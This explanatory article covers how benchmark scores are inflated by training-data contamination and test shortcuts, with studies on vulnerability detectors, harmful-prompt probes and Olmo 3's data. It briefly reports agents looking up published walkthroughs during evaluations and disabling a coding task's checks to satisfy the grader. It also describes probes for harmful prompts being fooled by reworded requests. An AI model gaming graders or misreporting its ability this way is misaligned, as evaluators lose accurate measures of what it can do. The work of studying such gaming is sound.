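# When a Benchmark Score Reflects Training Data Rather Than Capability

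## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words of a published maths problem: "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The rest of the problem is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The model wrote it out word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmark scores are the usual evidence for claims about what an AI model can do. Such claims are normally about a capability, which is a skill the model can apply to problems it was not trained on, across the range the claim covers. A model that was trained on the benchmark's problems may score just as well without the skill.

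Models learn their skills from training data, the text and other material that an automatic procedure uses to set their internal parameters. Much of this data comes from the web, and later rounds of training add worked examples and problems with checkable answers. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing was added to the data in any round. A problem written after the cutoff cannot have been in the data, though a very similar older problem may have been.

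Published definitions of capability require more than one benchmark result. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance well above a baseline across a range of questions and prompts, and that performance must hold up when the wording changes slightly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a regularity that appears only across many similar items. In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the set is only one sample from that universe. Accounting for this sampling variation does not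 correct for questions that were in a model's training data.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality can't be observed directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to benchmarks by separating the phenomenon, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a widely used maths benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The connection between any of these can fail. For example, questions from a calculator-free exam use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them does not predict performance on larger numbers. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in the paper, only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct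 validity. The paper's assessment of GSM8K is a useful example of how to read a score. It finds the benchmark generally valid for grade-school maths, but says that leaked questions have probably raised scores over the years and that any claim that it measures "logical reasoning" needs more argument.

### Goodhart's law

A score can stop tracking a skill when people try to raise the score. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, warned that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control events. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

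*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four mechanisms that go by that name. Here, G is the skill and M is the benchmark score.

Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If M is G plus random error, choosing the model with the highest M selects for both skill and lucky error, so the winner's skill will tend to fall short of its score. If skill and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a model that scores ten points above average has an expected skill only five points above average. This happens on every leaderboard and is usually harmless because, as Garrabrant noted in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the top scorer remains the best choice, and a second test with independent errors gives a fair estimate of how good it is. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that if the error follows a power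 law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores. A leaderboard where leaked answers add many points to a few models' scores is probably closer to that case.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held in the observed range breaks down outside it. Examiners have long experience of how bar exam scores relate to legal skill in human candidates. That relationship may not hold for a language model, which, unlike any of those candidates, may have been trained on most of the web. Garrabrant also classes many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart. In overfitting, a model fits particular data so closely that it does badly on anything else.

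The causal variant of Goodhart's law best fits contamination, which is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. In this variant, someone raises the metric M in a way that does not work through the goal G. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters pupils' marks, which raises the marks without teaching the pupils anything. Training on the test raises a model's score in a similar way. Choosing among finished models does not have this effect, because it leaves their performance unchanged. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives no AI example of causal Goodhart because its author could not think of a good one, but contamination looks like one.

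Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent who exploits the measure for its own aims, such as a developer who trains on a test to climb a leaderboard. This can happen, but most misleading scores can be explained without it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists four routes by which public test items reach training data. First, web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files. Second, they pick up blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions that repeat the problems. Third, collections of questions and answers for later training rounds may include benchmark-like items. The fourth route, deliberate inclusion, is the only one that involves intent.

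Developers try to filter test items out of training data, typically by looking for shared runs of words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) points out that such filters miss rewordings. Training corpora have also grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020, which leaves far more room for test material. NIST evidently takes accidental contamination seriously. In July 2026, PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that the agency had begun testing models on data it keeps from their developers, to avoid inflated scores.

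Even if filtering removed every test item from the training data, developers could still inflate benchmark scores without cheating. They try many datasets and training methods and keep those that raise the public scores. Bean and colleagues observe that over time this selects techniques that suit the popular tests in particular.

### Four sources of a misleading score

An artefact is a score, or part of one, that comes from the training data or the test's construction rather than from the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Four sources of artefacts matter here, and they need different checks because they arise in different places.

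Exact contamination means that the training data contain test problems or answers word for word. Soft contamination means that they contain rewordings or close equivalents, such as a programming exercise solved in another language or a murder mystery retold in a new setting with the same chain of clues. Spiesberger and colleagues stress that soft contamination need not come from a leak, since two people can independently write much the same exercise. It typically leads to what they call shallow generalisation, where the model improves on problems typical of the benchmark without improving at the wider skill.

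Spurious features are part of the test itself, so deleting every test item from the training data would not remove them. Suppose that in a collection of program code, the functions with security flaws happen to be longer than the safe ones. Length then correlates with the right answer without causing it, and a model can use it as a shortcut, answering correctly without the skill being tested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in models that grade answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a grader may learn to favour length, and selecting by its grades then yields longer answers that are no better.

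The remaining source of misleading scores arises only during the test. Many current tests let a model act as an agent, using tools over many steps, and an agent with internet access can look up the answer. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found models searching for published walkthroughs of capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string. They call this solution contamination, although the model did not get the answer from its training data. In grader gaming, a related problem, the agent does not find the answer but satisfies the automatic scorer anyway, for instance by disabling the checks in a coding task. Evidence of both is in the trace, the full record of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one.

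Other faults push scores down. Ambiguous wording, a scoring program that misreads a correct answer, or an unlucky sample of the model's output can each cause a model to be marked wrong on a question it can answer. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required a structured output format, which can itself be difficult to produce. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping questions in the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of Qwen models that had not been trained for conversation. These faults do not result from exposure, and they do not cancel out its effects. Training that only teaches a model the expected format also raises its score, and the increase looks like new skill.

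### How much exposure inflates a score

A simple model makes the effect of contamination concrete. Let e be the share of test items that the model was exposed to in training, a_s its accuracy on those items, and a_n its accuracy on new ones. The score S is then

S = e·a_s + (1 − e)·a_n.

If 30% of a benchmark's items were exposed in training (e = 0.3), and a model answers 90% of those correctly (a_s = 0.9) and 60% of the new ones (a_n = 0.6), its score is S = 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69. That is 9 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new items. In general, the inflation is S − a_n = e·(a_s − a_n). *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit et al., 2024) calls this inflation "estimated performance gain" and measures it as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the part that looks clean.

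The share of a benchmark that was exposed therefore does not measure how much the score is inflated, though people often quote it as if it did. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, estimates that 52% of the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions was contaminated, but that this had virtually no effect on the score. In the formula, a_s was about equal to a_n.

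Outsiders seldom know e because most developers keep their training data secret. Even with access to the data, it is unclear what should count as exposure. Singh and colleagues ask whether half a problem is enough, or a full copy that occurs once among 1.4 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Testing the model's behaviour only partly overcomes this secrecy, because exposure may leave no trace that the chosen test can detect (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026, *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*).

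Accuracy on exposed items is also hard to estimate, because a model does not remember everything it has read. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that exposed every test item, so e was 1. A model trained further on three full copies of six benchmarks and 10,000 clean examples averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. The same starting model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples, so the leak added 10.8 points. The contaminated model still got almost half the items wrong, and a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored higher, at 61.2%. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) finds that, in small models, later training on fresh data reduces the effect of test items seen earlier.

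Some published estimates of the gain from contamination do not measure it. Reddy and Karmakar put the gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at about 4 points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by a fixed 0.4. That method assumes the difference between exposed and new items that an estimate is supposed to find.

The formula can be wrong even when all its terms are known, because it assumes that exposed and new items are equally hard. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy items are more likely to recur online. Suppose the model in the worked example would have scored 0.75 on the exposed items without having seen them. Its overall score without exposure would then have been 0.645, and the true inflation would be 4.5 points rather than the 9 points the formula gives.

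A more serious problem is that the formula can underestimate inflation, because it assumes that exposure to some items does not help with the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues trained the open model Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the half the model had not seen, but hardly changed on another detective benchmark. With e = 0.5, the formula estimates the inflation at 0.3 points, although the score had risen by more than 21. The apparently clean part of a contaminated benchmark can therefore be a poor substitute for new problems.

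### The order of the checks

There is no settled procedure for judging a benchmark score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A sensible order is to check the test first, because a flaw there affects the score of every model tested, and then the training data, the model's behaviour and the record of its work.

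1. Can a model pass the test without the skill, by using surface patterns in the dataset?
2. If the training data are open, do they contain the test items or close equivalents?
3. If the data are secret, does the model behave as though it has seen the items?
4. Does the score hold up on new problems, and on old ones with the wording or numbers altered?
5. If the model worked as an agent, how did it obtain its answers?
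6. Has the model produced correct results that could not have been in its training data?

The last question matters most when the answers to the earlier ones are bad. In the worked example, the model had seen 30% of the items but still solved 60% of the problems it hadn't seen.

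## Checking whether a test can be passed without the skill

The first check is to give a crude method only part of each question and see how well it scores. If that part does not hold enough information for anyone to work out the answer, a score well above guessing has to come from patterns in the dataset. The idea comes from tests of language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers that received only the second sentence did well on these tests.

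This check needs neither the training data nor the model whose score is in question, because it examines only the test.

### Finding security flaws by counting words

Many researchers have trained models to detect vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers on these detectors, published from 2020 to 2024 at the leading software engineering and security venues. In 88% of the papers, the detector's task was to label one function, judged on its own, as "vulnerable" or "secure". A function is a named block of code that does a particular job when other code calls it.

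From their own experience of security work, the three authors doubted that anyone could answer this question reliably. Their example is CVE-2021-29599, an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws. The flaw is in a function in TensorFlow Lite, a library for running models on phones and other small devices. The function splits a block of numbers into equal pieces, and the code that calls it supplies the number of pieces, `num_splits`. Before splitting the block, the function checks that its size divides evenly by `num_splits`. If `num_splits` is zero, that division crashes the program.

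Nothing inside the function rules out a zero, but all the code that calls it might, and then no attacker could cause the crash. The function's text would be the same in both cases, so reading it more carefully would not show whether the crash is possible.

To find out how common this is, two of the authors spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions labeled "vulnerable", 100 from each of three popular datasets (BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul). They first read the code change that fixed each flaw to decide whether the function had really caused it, and found that only 151 had. For every one of those 151, they needed to know something outside the function, usually what another function did or what values a caller could pass in. For each of 90 functions labeled "secure", they also tried to invent a reasonable program in which it would be vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82. In total, 233 of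 the 241 functions, or 97%, could not be judged without their context.

The 151 were real flaws in real programs. The 82 are weaker evidence, because many C functions will crash if an imaginary caller passes them a bad value. A label can also be undecidable and still be partly predictable. A function that divides by an unchecked number is more likely to be vulnerable than one that does no division, so a security reviewer would sensibly look at it first, and a detector could legitimately beat chance in the same way. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, cite a much lower figure from another large benchmark, where about one CVE in six has a label that nobody could reliably recover from the code supplied. That is a different measure on different data, but it suggests that the share of unanswerable questions depends a good deal on how one counts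 them.

Risse and colleagues then built their crude method. They trained a simple classifier on nothing but how often each word occurs in a function, which throws away the order of the statements and with it nearly everything the code does. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. They compared it with the best published detectors by F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged functions whose label is "vulnerable") with recall R (the share of functions with that label that the detector flags):

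F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what a detector would score by always giving the same answer. A detector that flags every function has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of functions labeled "vulnerable", so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). The last column of the table gives this score for each dataset, assuming p is the same in the test set as in the full dataset.

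| Dataset | Share with the label "vulnerable" | F1, leading detector | F1, word counts | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

On BigVul, word counts alone get most of the way from 0.09 to the leading score. On Devign, F1 is a poor guide because flagging everything beats the word counts and nearly matches the leading detector. Accuracy is more informative there, at 52% for always answering "secure", 63% for word counts and 68% for the leading detector. Word counts therefore achieve roughly 11 of the 16 points that the leading detector gains over a constant answer. On DiverseVul, word counts achieve almost nothing.

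The labels give a separate reason to distrust the 0.96 on BigVul. Of the 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" that were checked, only 39 contained the flaw that the label implied, mainly because BigVul's makers gave the label to every function that a security fix changed. A fix that adds a size parameter to one function also changes each function that calls it, so the callers get the label too. A perfect detector that flagged all the real flaws and nothing else would find 39% of the labelled functions, so its F1 could be at most 2 × 0.39 / 1.39, or about 0.56. If the sample is roughly representative, a detector that scores 0.96 is matching something other than the presence of a flaw.

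### What a crude baseline cannot prove

Risse and colleagues' experiment shows that a detector can score high on BigVul without the skill, so a high score there is not evidence of the skill. It does not show that the leading detectors count words. If pupils can pass a multiple-choice exam by always picking the longest answer, the exam is bad, but a pupil who knows the subject will pass it too. Risse and colleagues say they did not prove that the leading detectors use spurious features, though in their discussion they also call such features the only plausible explanation for the scores. Their experiment supports only the first statement.

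On DiverseVul, word counts reach only 0.11, so they can't explain the leading detector's score of 0.48. That score might reflect some real ability to recognise dangerous code, or a more elaborate shortcut, such as a pattern in the order of statements, which word counts can't capture. A low score from a crude method therefore rules out one family of shortcuts, but it doesn't show that passing the test requires the skill.

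A next step is to rescore the stronger model on only the questions the crude method gets wrong. If its advantage disappears, the two probably rely on similar patterns. This works badly when labels are noisy, because many of the remaining questions will have wrong answers in the key. Changing the code and checking whether the verdict changes is a better way to learn what a particular detector relies on.

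### Changing what should matter and what should not

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, tested vulnerability detectors with two kinds of code edit. The first kind changes something else in the code but keeps the vulnerability, while the second removes the vulnerability and changes little else. A detector that has the skill should give the same answer after the first kind of edit and a different answer after the second.

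If a program reserves 10 bytes of memory and then copies 40 bytes into them, the extra bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the reserved space. Attackers have long used this flaw to take control of programs. It exists whenever the program copies more bytes than it reserved. Reserving 40 bytes or copying only 10 would remove the flaw, but other changes to a single number, such as reserving 9 bytes or copying 41, would leave it in place.

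Das and colleagues wrote rules like this for ten common kinds of flaw and applied them to five detectors trained on SARD, a large collection of mostly small test programs that NIST maintains. Only about 2% of verdicts changed after edits that kept the flaw, but the detectors still labeled the code "vulnerable" about 84% of the time after edits that removed it. LineVul never changed its verdict after an edit of either kind that targeted a flaw, although one category had no flaw-preserving edits. A program that always printed "vulnerable" would have produced the same results on these files.

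The detectors also reacted to edits that don't change what a program does. Das and colleagues inserted a condition that can never be true, `if(0==1) return;`, at the start of each function. This cut recall by 29 points for DeepWukong and 21 for ReVeal. The dataset is the likely cause. In 326 SARD files, the "fixed" version of a program differs from the flawed one by an impossible condition such as `if(5!=5)`, which stops the dangerous line from ever running. A detector trained on these files can learn that an impossible condition means "fixed". This may not fully explain the result, since ReVeal reacted similarly on real code from FFmpeg and QEMU. DeepDFA, which follows only how data move through a program, did not react.

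The 84% is an average over very uneven results. For flaws that involve unsafe functions for reading input, two of the five detectors changed their verdict after every edit that removed the flaw. The edited programs also came from the collection on which the detectors had trained, so some of the unchanged verdicts may reflect memorisation of the original program, which would be a different kind of artefact.

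### Vulnerable code and its patched version

When developers fix a security flaw, the patched function usually has nearly the same length, names and style as the vulnerable one, so a detector that relies on those features cannot tell the two apart. Paired tests include both versions. A detector that labels them the same way is right about exactly one and scores 50%. Under a stricter rule that gives credit only when both labels are right, random guessing scores 25% on average and a constant answer scores zero.

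Risse and colleagues mention earlier work by two of them in which leading detectors did barely better than chance at telling flawed functions from patched ones. Ding and colleagues made such comparisons better known with PrimeVul, a dataset they published in 2024, for which they also removed duplicates and tightened the labels. Lu and Lagaisse write in *From Lab to Reality* (2025) that PrimeVul showed even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could perform almost at random under realistic conditions. They built a newer set of 263 pairs from 200 flaws in Linux and the Chromium browser, all disclosed from May 2025 onwards, after the models they tested had been released. Most of those models could not reliably tell flawed code from patched code either.

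The most detailed paired study is CWE-Trace, which Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) describe in *Calibration Without Comprehension*. It contains 834 samples from the Linux kernel, half of them vulnerable and half patched. The flaws date from 2024 or earlier in 628 samples and from 2025 in the other 206. When a flaw involves several functions or a definition in another file, the sample includes them, which partly addresses the complaint about missing context.

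The eight language models that Zibaeirad and Vieira tested without further training scored at most 52.1% overall. Most scored close to 50%, but with opposite biases. The paper's directional index measures this bias as accuracy on vulnerable samples minus accuracy on patched ones. On the older samples, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 called almost everything vulnerable. Averaged over questions with and without a hint about the type of flaw, it was right about 97.4% of the vulnerable code and 2.6% of the patched code, for an index of +94.8 points. GPT-4.1-mini called almost everything safe and was right about 6.9% of the vulnerable code and 92.4% of the patched code, for an index of −85.5. The average scores don't show this bias, and DeepSeek-R1 would have scored very high on a test with few patched samples.

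The study also includes an example of a score that rose without the skill. Qwen3-4B began with an overall accuracy of 11.9%, far below chance, because it often declined to give a verdict and the scoring counted that as an error. Further training on five vulnerability datasets raised its accuracy to between 40.2% and 50.4%. Most of the increase came from giving verdicts more often, and those verdicts were no more accurate than guessing.

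These models were all small or already dated in 2026, and they had to answer immediately, without tools or worked examples. Stronger models have since found vulnerabilities in real software, so the results are weak evidence of what language models in general can do.

### When contamination does not help

CWE-Trace also provides evidence about contamination. About 60% of its older flaws appear in at least one of the datasets used for further training, but Zibaeirad and Vieira found that the retrained models did not consistently do better on those flaws. When they trained Qwen3-4B on one of the datasets, its accuracy rose by 33.2 points on flaws that the training data covered and by 36.0 points on flaws that it did not.

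Their explanation is that a shared CVE number is a poor sign that the model saw the vulnerable function in training. The fix for one flaw may change dozens of functions, and all of them carry the same CVE number in the training data. The model may therefore have trained only on the harmless ones. They checked eight flaws that appeared in both the test and the training portion of one dataset, and the vulnerable function was missing from the training portion in all eight cases.

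They also estimate that 84% of the nominally contaminated samples carried no usable memorisation signal, but their own counts do not support that number. Of the 281 samples they examined, 88 had the wrong flaw type and 49 lacked the vulnerable function, the two faults they consider serious enough to destroy the signal. That makes at most 137 samples, or 49%, if no sample had both faults. The direct comparison of covered and uncovered flaws is better evidence that overlap with the training data did not inflate the scores.

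### Testing on somebody else's dataset

Developers usually train a detector on one part of a dataset and test it on another, so any quirk of the dataset appears in both. Testing on a dataset that other people built from other sources should remove some of the advantage the detector gains from those quirks.

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested models on BenchVul, a hand-checked benchmark with 50 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions for each of 25 especially dangerous types of flaw. A UniXcoder model trained on BigVul scored 0.776 on BigVul's own test portion but 0.519 on BenchVul, which is close to guessing because half of BenchVul's functions are vulnerable. When trained on another dataset, CVEfixes, UniXcoder scored 0.713 on that dataset's test portion and 0.607 on BenchVul.

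Shortcuts are only one possible reason for such a drop. BigVul consists largely of memory errors in C and C++, whereas BenchVul also covers flaws typical of websites. A model that had learned to spot memory errors would lose points on the website flaws. That loss would count against a claim that the model detects vulnerabilities in general, but not against a claim that it detects memory errors.

The same paper shows how easily a cross-dataset test can overstate a model's ability. Li and colleagues assembled a cleaner training set, TitanVul, and a model trained on it scored 0.584 on TitanVul's own test portion but 0.767 on BenchVul. They take this as a sign of better generalisation, and it may well be one. But they drew both collections from the same seven public datasets and used language models to filter both for genuine flaws, so BenchVul is closer to TitanVul than to BigVul. Adding synthetic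 examples to the training data raised the BenchVul score to 0.874, but the program that generated those examples had also supplied part of BenchVul. They removed duplicates, but examples from the same generator can still be similar in style.

Independent test data is hard to find in vulnerability detection. Li and colleagues found that 69.8% of the vulnerabilities in PrimeVul also occur in DiverseVul. Nong and colleagues report that, of 90 vulnerability datasets with possible leakage between training and test data, 49 came with no discussion of it.

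Nong and colleagues and Risse and colleagues both point to a different kind of test, which asks the model for an input that triggers the flaw and then runs the program on it. The result depends on whether the program crashes, rather than on a label that could be wrong or that the model could guess. These tests take a lot of work to build. Nong and colleagues describe one benchmark whose makers worked through 448 CVEs and ended up with 23 working exploits. A successful exploit also doesn't show whether the model worked it out or recalled it from training data.

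### Detectors of malicious prompts

The same checks apply to detectors that guard language models against misuse. Some of these detectors are probes, which are simple classifiers that predict whether a prompt is harmful from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the prompt. Probes are appealing because the model might represent harmfulness in a form that a simple classifier can pick out. High accuracy on a test doesn't by itself show this, because a probe could get the same accuracy from a pattern in the wording.

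Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on pairs of datasets, one of harmful requests and one of ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same pair. As a baseline, they also tested a classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. As with the vulnerability datasets, this result shows only that the test was easy to pass using wording alone.

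To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests in a different form, the probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of them as harmless. Single words also triggered false alarms, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

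The first of these results is stronger than the second, because a probe that passes rephrased requests may simply pass anything unfamiliar. The same paper suggests this: probes trained on one collection of harmful requests caught at most 43% of the requests in two others, and in one case none. The rewrites are also in rather odd English, because the instructions asked for harmless words that sound like the harmful ones. Still, a probe that flags most requests about making bread has not isolated harmfulness.

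*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used a milder test on a larger scale. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts, then trained each probe on 17 of them and tested it on the one left out. He scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher danger score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For probes on the model Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 with the usual method of testing to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Across four models, the drop was between 0.08 and 0.165.

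Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only ordinary ones, so a probe could classify those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin removed 14 internal features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, and the AUC moved by 0.1 points. Other features seem to have made up for the loss, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts caused the drop in AUC on unfamiliar datasets. Datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt also showed large drops. The AUC of 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets is still far above chance, so the inflated 0.996 is not a reason to dismiss the probes.

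When Wang and colleagues asked three of the underlying models directly, in words, whether the prompts were harmful, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of them correctly. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the models cannot recognise harm. However, Wang and colleagues asked only about the original prompts, not the harmless rewrites, so we don't know how the models would have judged the request about bread.

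## Looking for test material in the training data

Olmo 3 is one of the few recent language models whose training data is public, so anyone can search that data for test questions. Because most developers keep their training data secret, much of the best evidence about contamination comes from Olmo models and from small models that researchers trained themselves.

### Matching words

The usual search for shared runs of words has four steps.

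1. Put both texts in a standard form, for instance by removing capitals and punctuation.
2. Cut each test item into every possible run of n consecutive words. An item of m words gives m − n + 1 runs.
3. Look up each run in an index of the runs in the training data.
4. Flag the item if any of its runs turns up, or if more than a set share of them do.

OpenAI checked for overlap by matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Requiring only a short match flags stock phrases, while requiring a long one misses copies with small edits.

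Suppose a test includes this question: "A farmer has 12 hens. Each hen lays 5 eggs a week. How many eggs does the farmer collect in 4 weeks?" It has 22 words, so it contains ten 13-word runs. Now suppose the training data contain this: "Twelve printers each produce five posters every week. Over four weeks, how many posters come out?" The longest run the two questions share is "how many", so a search for matching 13-word runs finds nothing. But both have the same solution, 12 × 5 × 4 = 240, so a model trained on the second question has already practised the calculation needed for the first.

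The search also produces false positives. A reading test built on Wikipedia passages will match training data that includes those passages, even if the test's questions and answers appear nowhere in the data.

Developers still miss exact copies of test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark word for word in the data used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The Olmo team had reported the model's ZebraLogic score and has since fixed the error.

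### Matching meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness for two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. A search by meaning compares every test item with every piece of the training data and keeps the closest matches. The farmer and the printers would probably come out fairly close. So might the farmer and an article about keeping hens, which is why somebody still has to read the matches.

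Spiesberger and colleagues ran such a search on about 260 GB of Olmo 3's data. The search covered all the data from its later training rounds and a 1% sample from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each programming problem and each of five training datasets, they took 100 candidates from the most similar matches. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was equivalent to the problem, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones Flash flagged.

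A training item counted as an equivalent if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, asks for a function that turns a list of lists into one plain list. The training data contained a function that did this but shared very little code with the benchmark's solution. The training function calls itself on each inner list, whereas the benchmark's solution works through a stack of lists still to be unpacked.

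The search found equivalents for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. It found few for ZebraLogic, apart from the exact copies, and none for the murder mysteries in MuSR. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures may somewhat understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and may have removed the equivalents that were easiest to catch.

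Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the first judge missed some equivalents in the 190 pairs they checked by hand. But it also flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not equivalent, and one flag among 100 candidates is enough to count a problem as contaminated. At a 5.5% rate, a problem with no equivalents would still get at least one flag more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰), if the errors were independent. The CodeForces figure therefore depends heavily on how many mistakes the second judge removed. A more cautious figure is 28.4%, the share of CodeForces problems whose closest match was an equivalent. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the sampled candidates were equivalents, far more than false alarms could explain.

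Finding no test material in a sample is also weak evidence that the full pretraining data contains none. If the full data contained 50 equivalents of MuSR stories, a 1% sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

### Training on the equivalents

The MuSR experiment described earlier, in which exact copies of half the benchmark raised Olmo 3's score on both halves, was part of a larger study. Spiesberger and colleagues also finetuned the model on equivalents and did the same with two other benchmarks. Finetuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked solutions. Each time, the researchers tested Olmo 3 on the original problems from both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its MuSR equivalents are the most heavily altered of three versions.

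| Benchmark | Trained on | Before | After, seen half | After, unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | TrueDetective: 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | equivalents | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | rewordings | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1 → 49.3 |
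| MBPP | exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | HumanEval: 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP | equivalents | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3 → 67.0 |

On both halves of MuSR, new stories with altered clues were as effective as exact copies. MuSR generated its mysteries from logic trees of a fixed kind, with two suspects each, so 125 worked examples may be enough to teach the pattern.

Results differed on the other benchmarks. Rewordings of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly raised accuracy, and a version that also shuffled the clues and swapped the categories lowered it to about 28%. Equivalents of MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, more than the score on MBPP itself.

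Shallow generalisation therefore fits the MuSR result best, but even for MuSR the evidence is incomplete. Random guessing on TrueDetective scores about 24%, and Olmo 3 began at 28%, so the model could have improved at solving mysteries while those stories remained too hard for it. ARC-Challenge is also a weak control for ZebraLogic, because it consists of science questions. The experiment clearly shows that gains can spread within a benchmark, but it provides much less evidence about how far they spread outside it.

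In these runs the model trained only on material from the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture of 10,000 examples, of which 500 were equivalents of MuSR problems, four for each problem in the seen half. After ten passes through the mixture, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than versions trained on clean examples. The result is less firm for Olmo 3 than for the two Qwen models. Olmo 3 showed no difference on that half after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the clean version got worse.

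The rate of four equivalents per 10,000 examples was estimated from MBPP and is realistic for it, since programmers have written out similar exercises many times. The rate is probably too high for MuSR, for which the search found no equivalents.

### How much exposure matters

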